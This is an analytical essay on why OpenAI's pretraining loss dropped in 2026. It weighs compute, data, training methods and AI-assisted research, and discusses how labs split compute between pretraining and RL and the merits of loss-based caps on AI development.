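In 2026, OpenAI could have done a training run with three times GPT-4.5's compute. A run with 270 times GPT-4.5's compute would need at least 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or around 10 million H100s for three months, which is about six times the capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. So if GPT-4.5's small improvement was normal for its size, OpenAI's methods must have improved far faster than usual, and we can't tell from the loss whether GPT-6 was a bigger run. If GPT-4.5 fell short because of bugs or poor execution, a moderately larger run would be enough to explain the result. The forecast is probably right, but it could be wrong if the new methods were good enough.

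Epoch AI's forecast covers all training compute, so confirming it wouldn't show whether pretraining had grown. Suppose GPT-4.5 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all for pretraining, and GPT-6 used 10²⁶ for pretraining and 10²⁶ for RL. GPT-6 would then have used more compute in total but less for pretraining. Anthropic has disclosed that some models at the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows that a leading lab did not need such large runs.

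### What caused the fall in loss

If a lab repeats its 2024 recipe with ten times the compute and the loss lands where the scaling law predicts, the lab could have had that improvement earlier by scaling up. If it gets the improvement from better data or a better architecture with the same compute, then either researchers had paid too little attention to pretraining or they needed the time to find the new methods, and a lack of chips was not the obstacle.

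Gains from more compute alone are stronger evidence than gains from new methods against the explanation that pretraining slowed because it hit a limit, though gains from new methods are still evidence against a permanent limit.

#### More compute

gw thinks the fall has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research all at once, and then used chips that had been piling up in the meantime. Large runs usually last three or four months, and gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. That leaves room for several runs of increasing size, possibly overlapping. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's analysis of the losses for omitting it.

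The timing is plausible, and OpenAI certainly had more chips than in 2024. Two years of accumulated research would explain one sudden improvement, but about three quarters of the fall came after GPT-5.5. Most of that later fall has to come from the series of larger runs, which gw infers from the dates.

METR's study of Anthropic is evidence from inside a lab, though it concerns capability rather than loss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

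That finding is consistent with compute mattering a great deal. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year, with 10 from added compute and 5 from better methods, and now rises by 30, with 10 from compute and 20 from methods. Compute explains none of the acceleration but still accounts for a third of the progress. dprkay suggests reading METR's statement this way. That reading would also allow for a single jump in compute at Mythos.

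#### Better data

Patel and Han measured the separate contributions of data and model design to pretraining efficiency between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model whose designers had changed the optimiser, the activation functions and much else. The earliest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, the datasets drew on the whole web, and developers filtered them with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

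At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better model design a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

This makes data a strong candidate for the cause of the 2026 improvement, but the models tested were tiny. The largest used about a ten-millionth as much compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text and need a lot of it. They also did not test synthetic data, which labs use widely. If synthetic data works poorly, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to run out, since a lab can filter the same internet only so many times.

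Their account of model design matters more for OpenAI. They argue that model design has been valuable mainly because it makes larger runs possible, by preventing failures such as exploding gradients, where the changes to the parameters grow out of control. A lab that fixes such a problem can then use chips it already had. The improvement would look like the effect of more compute on a chart of loss, even though it depended on the research. OpenAI's reported trouble with optimisations that stopped working at scale is a problem of this sort, so it may be impossible to separate the effects of compute from those of researchers' attention in its case.

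#### Better training methods

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a developer who worked on pretraining for long enough could make very large improvements. Magic builds coding models and has far fewer chips than the leading labs. It compared its recipe with open base models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia, measuring loss in bits per byte of text so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't affect the results.

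Magic matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3 and would cost about $500,000. A run ten times as large, at about $4 million, had a lower loss than every open base model in the comparison. Magic calculates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

These are a vendor's own figures, and the advantage varies a lot by subject. Magic's recipe was 21 times as efficient as V4 Pro's on mathematics papers, 29 times on physics papers, 48 times on engineering papers and 120 times on computer science papers. A better optimiser or architecture should help about equally in every subject, so the spread suggests that part of the advantage comes from training data chosen to suit coding and AI research, which are Magic's priorities. The company says it gives less weight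 to subjects such as local news. Its smallest advantage on the research papers was still 12-fold, over a smaller DeepSeek model in mathematics.

Magic attributes the gain to tens of separate changes to architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Its first attempts at larger runs kept failing, so it worked on bugs and numerical precision before looking for efficiency gains. It also found that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones. A lab might neglect this slow, detailed work while its best researchers are busy with RL.

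The result is less informative about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose private recipes may already have been much better than the open ones. Magic did not test the base models of Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark, but it cites the two companies' own publications as indicating gains of 2.5 and 3.3 times over the earlier Kimi K2, so other developers were also improving quickly.

Magic's returns to scale may also have been weakening. Two successive tenfold increases in compute each cut its loss on private code by 9% or 10%, but the next one cut it by only 4%. The last increase also brought smaller gains on research papers and mathematical reasoning. Loss may have been nearing its floor, or Magic may have tuned its largest run less well. Either way, a better recipe helped far more than making the run ten times larger.

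#### Research done with AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The size of that acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other labs' models gave 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

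AI assistance is a poor explanation for why OpenAI's loss began to fall. A base model released in February 2026 must have finished pretraining by around the end of 2025, and the research behind it was older. METR itself thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. dprkay guesses that advances in pretraining take three to six months longer than advances in post-training to appear in released models. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out nine months after the break.

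nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale RL late, which would be a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough. If RL was the cause at Anthropic too, METR's 80% is too high, and Anthropic was speeding up RL in the same months that it was improving its base models.

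AI assistance could matter more in the future. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that much past progress on data came from training models on different datasets and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do in large numbers.

Better methods probably explain more of OpenAI's fall in loss than extra compute does, although the larger runs likely contributed too. A lab could settle the question by training two small models with the same amount of compute, one with its 2024 recipe and one with its 2026 recipe, and publishing both losses.

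### Whether the effort paid off

A lower loss is worth the money only if the finished model is better. Yet Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss.

This does not necessarily support the limit explanation, because the new pretraining may have improved scores while RL contributed less than before. Suppose a lab's score rose by 15 points in 2025, all from RL, and by another 15 in 2026, 5 from RL and 10 from pretraining. The trend would be straight, even though pretraining supplied most of the second year's progress.

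METR's hypothesis about output tokens fits that reading. It is partly that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between a strong base model and efficient use of additional tokens. If so, progress in 2024 and 2025 would have come mainly from longer and better reasoning, and more of it would have come from the base model in 2026. OpenAI would have returned to pretraining at about the time it needed a new source of gains, as the allocation explanation predicts. The hypothesis is untested, and the indices can't show what OpenAI's scores would have been without the new base models.

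The jump in capability at Mythos is better evidence that a larger pretraining run could still be worthwhile. dprkay finds Mythos Preview so much better than Opus 4.7 that faster algorithmic progress alone can't easily explain the gap. The Opus models then improved unusually fast, which dprkay attributes partly to distillation from Mythos. If so, the Mythos run also improved Anthropic's cheaper models. No published data separate the effect of Mythos's size from the effects of its data, methods and RL, so this evidence supports the allocation explanation only moderately.

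### More of both

OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing in 2026 that describes a retreat from RL. According to Techkoll's summary, Kaplan credits large-scale RL with large gains in capability that hardly changed the loss. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 at almost the same loss, which suggests that such gains continued after Anthropic had its new base model. At OpenAI, Chen defended pretraining in June 2026 without rejecting the company's bet on reasoning. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to new breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

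Growing budgets let labs expand both pretraining and RL. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute and gives 70 to pretraining and 30 to RL. A year later it has 400 units and gives 200 to each. RL has grown almost sevenfold, and pretraining has nearly tripled even though its share has fallen from 70% to 50%. Shen and colleagues found that roughly this pattern worked best in their chess models, with RL's share rising with the budget while pretraining also kept growing.

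Once RL takes up a large share of training compute, RL and pretraining have to grow at closer to the same rate. dprkay guesses that RL's share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again. A lab at 50% could double the share only by giving up pretraining altogether. If dprkay is right, the easy increases in RL's share that drew labs away from pretraining are over.

Labs therefore probably expanded both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with OpenAI turning more of its attention back to pretraining. In November 2025, Chen said that the company had been strengthening its pretraining for half a year. No lab has published how it divided its training compute in 2026, so the size of the shift is unknown.

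### Caps on pretraining loss

Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki for pacing AI development, in which labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, one drawback is that labs would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which brings its own alignment problems. This follows from the condition on marginal returns. A lab that has reached the limit would spend its next dollar on RL even if the return there is low, because more pretraining would add nothing it is allowed to use.

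If a equals b in the earlier formula, V = a ln P + b ln R, a lab with a budget of $1 billion and no cap spends $500 million on pretraining and $500 million on RL. If it reaches the cap after spending $100 million on pretraining, it moves the other $400 million to RL. The smaller pretraining run lowers V by 1.6a, and the extra RL restores 0.6a, more than a third of the loss.

A cap on pretraining that ruled out OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would still have allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's main products hardly needed a lower pretraining loss until 2026.

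Kaplan's other objection, in Lorica's summary, is that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Suppose a lab stays at the cap for a year and triples its pretraining efficiency. When the cap rises, the lab can immediately use that improvement and any chips it has added. Its next model may then be a much bigger step than the ones the cap prevented, and the people monitoring it will have had no experience with models in between.

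Rules that count only training compute have a different gap, because they can miss models trained efficiently. Magic's $4 million run used about a sixtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a frontier model in California and New York law, yet it reached a lower loss than much more expensive open models. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from "compute efficiency gains rather than absolute compute".

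| What the rule limits | How a lab could still improve its models |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Better pretraining methods, more RL, longer thinking |
| Pretraining loss | More RL, longer thinking |
| Compute for all training | Better methods in either stage, longer thinking |

Pachocki's proposal already allows measurements other than loss, so Kaplan's objection applies fully only to a cap based on loss alone. To cover both stages, a rule would also need a measurement taken after RL, with the model thinking for as long as its users would let it. A score on a capability index could work, and it would have caught o3.
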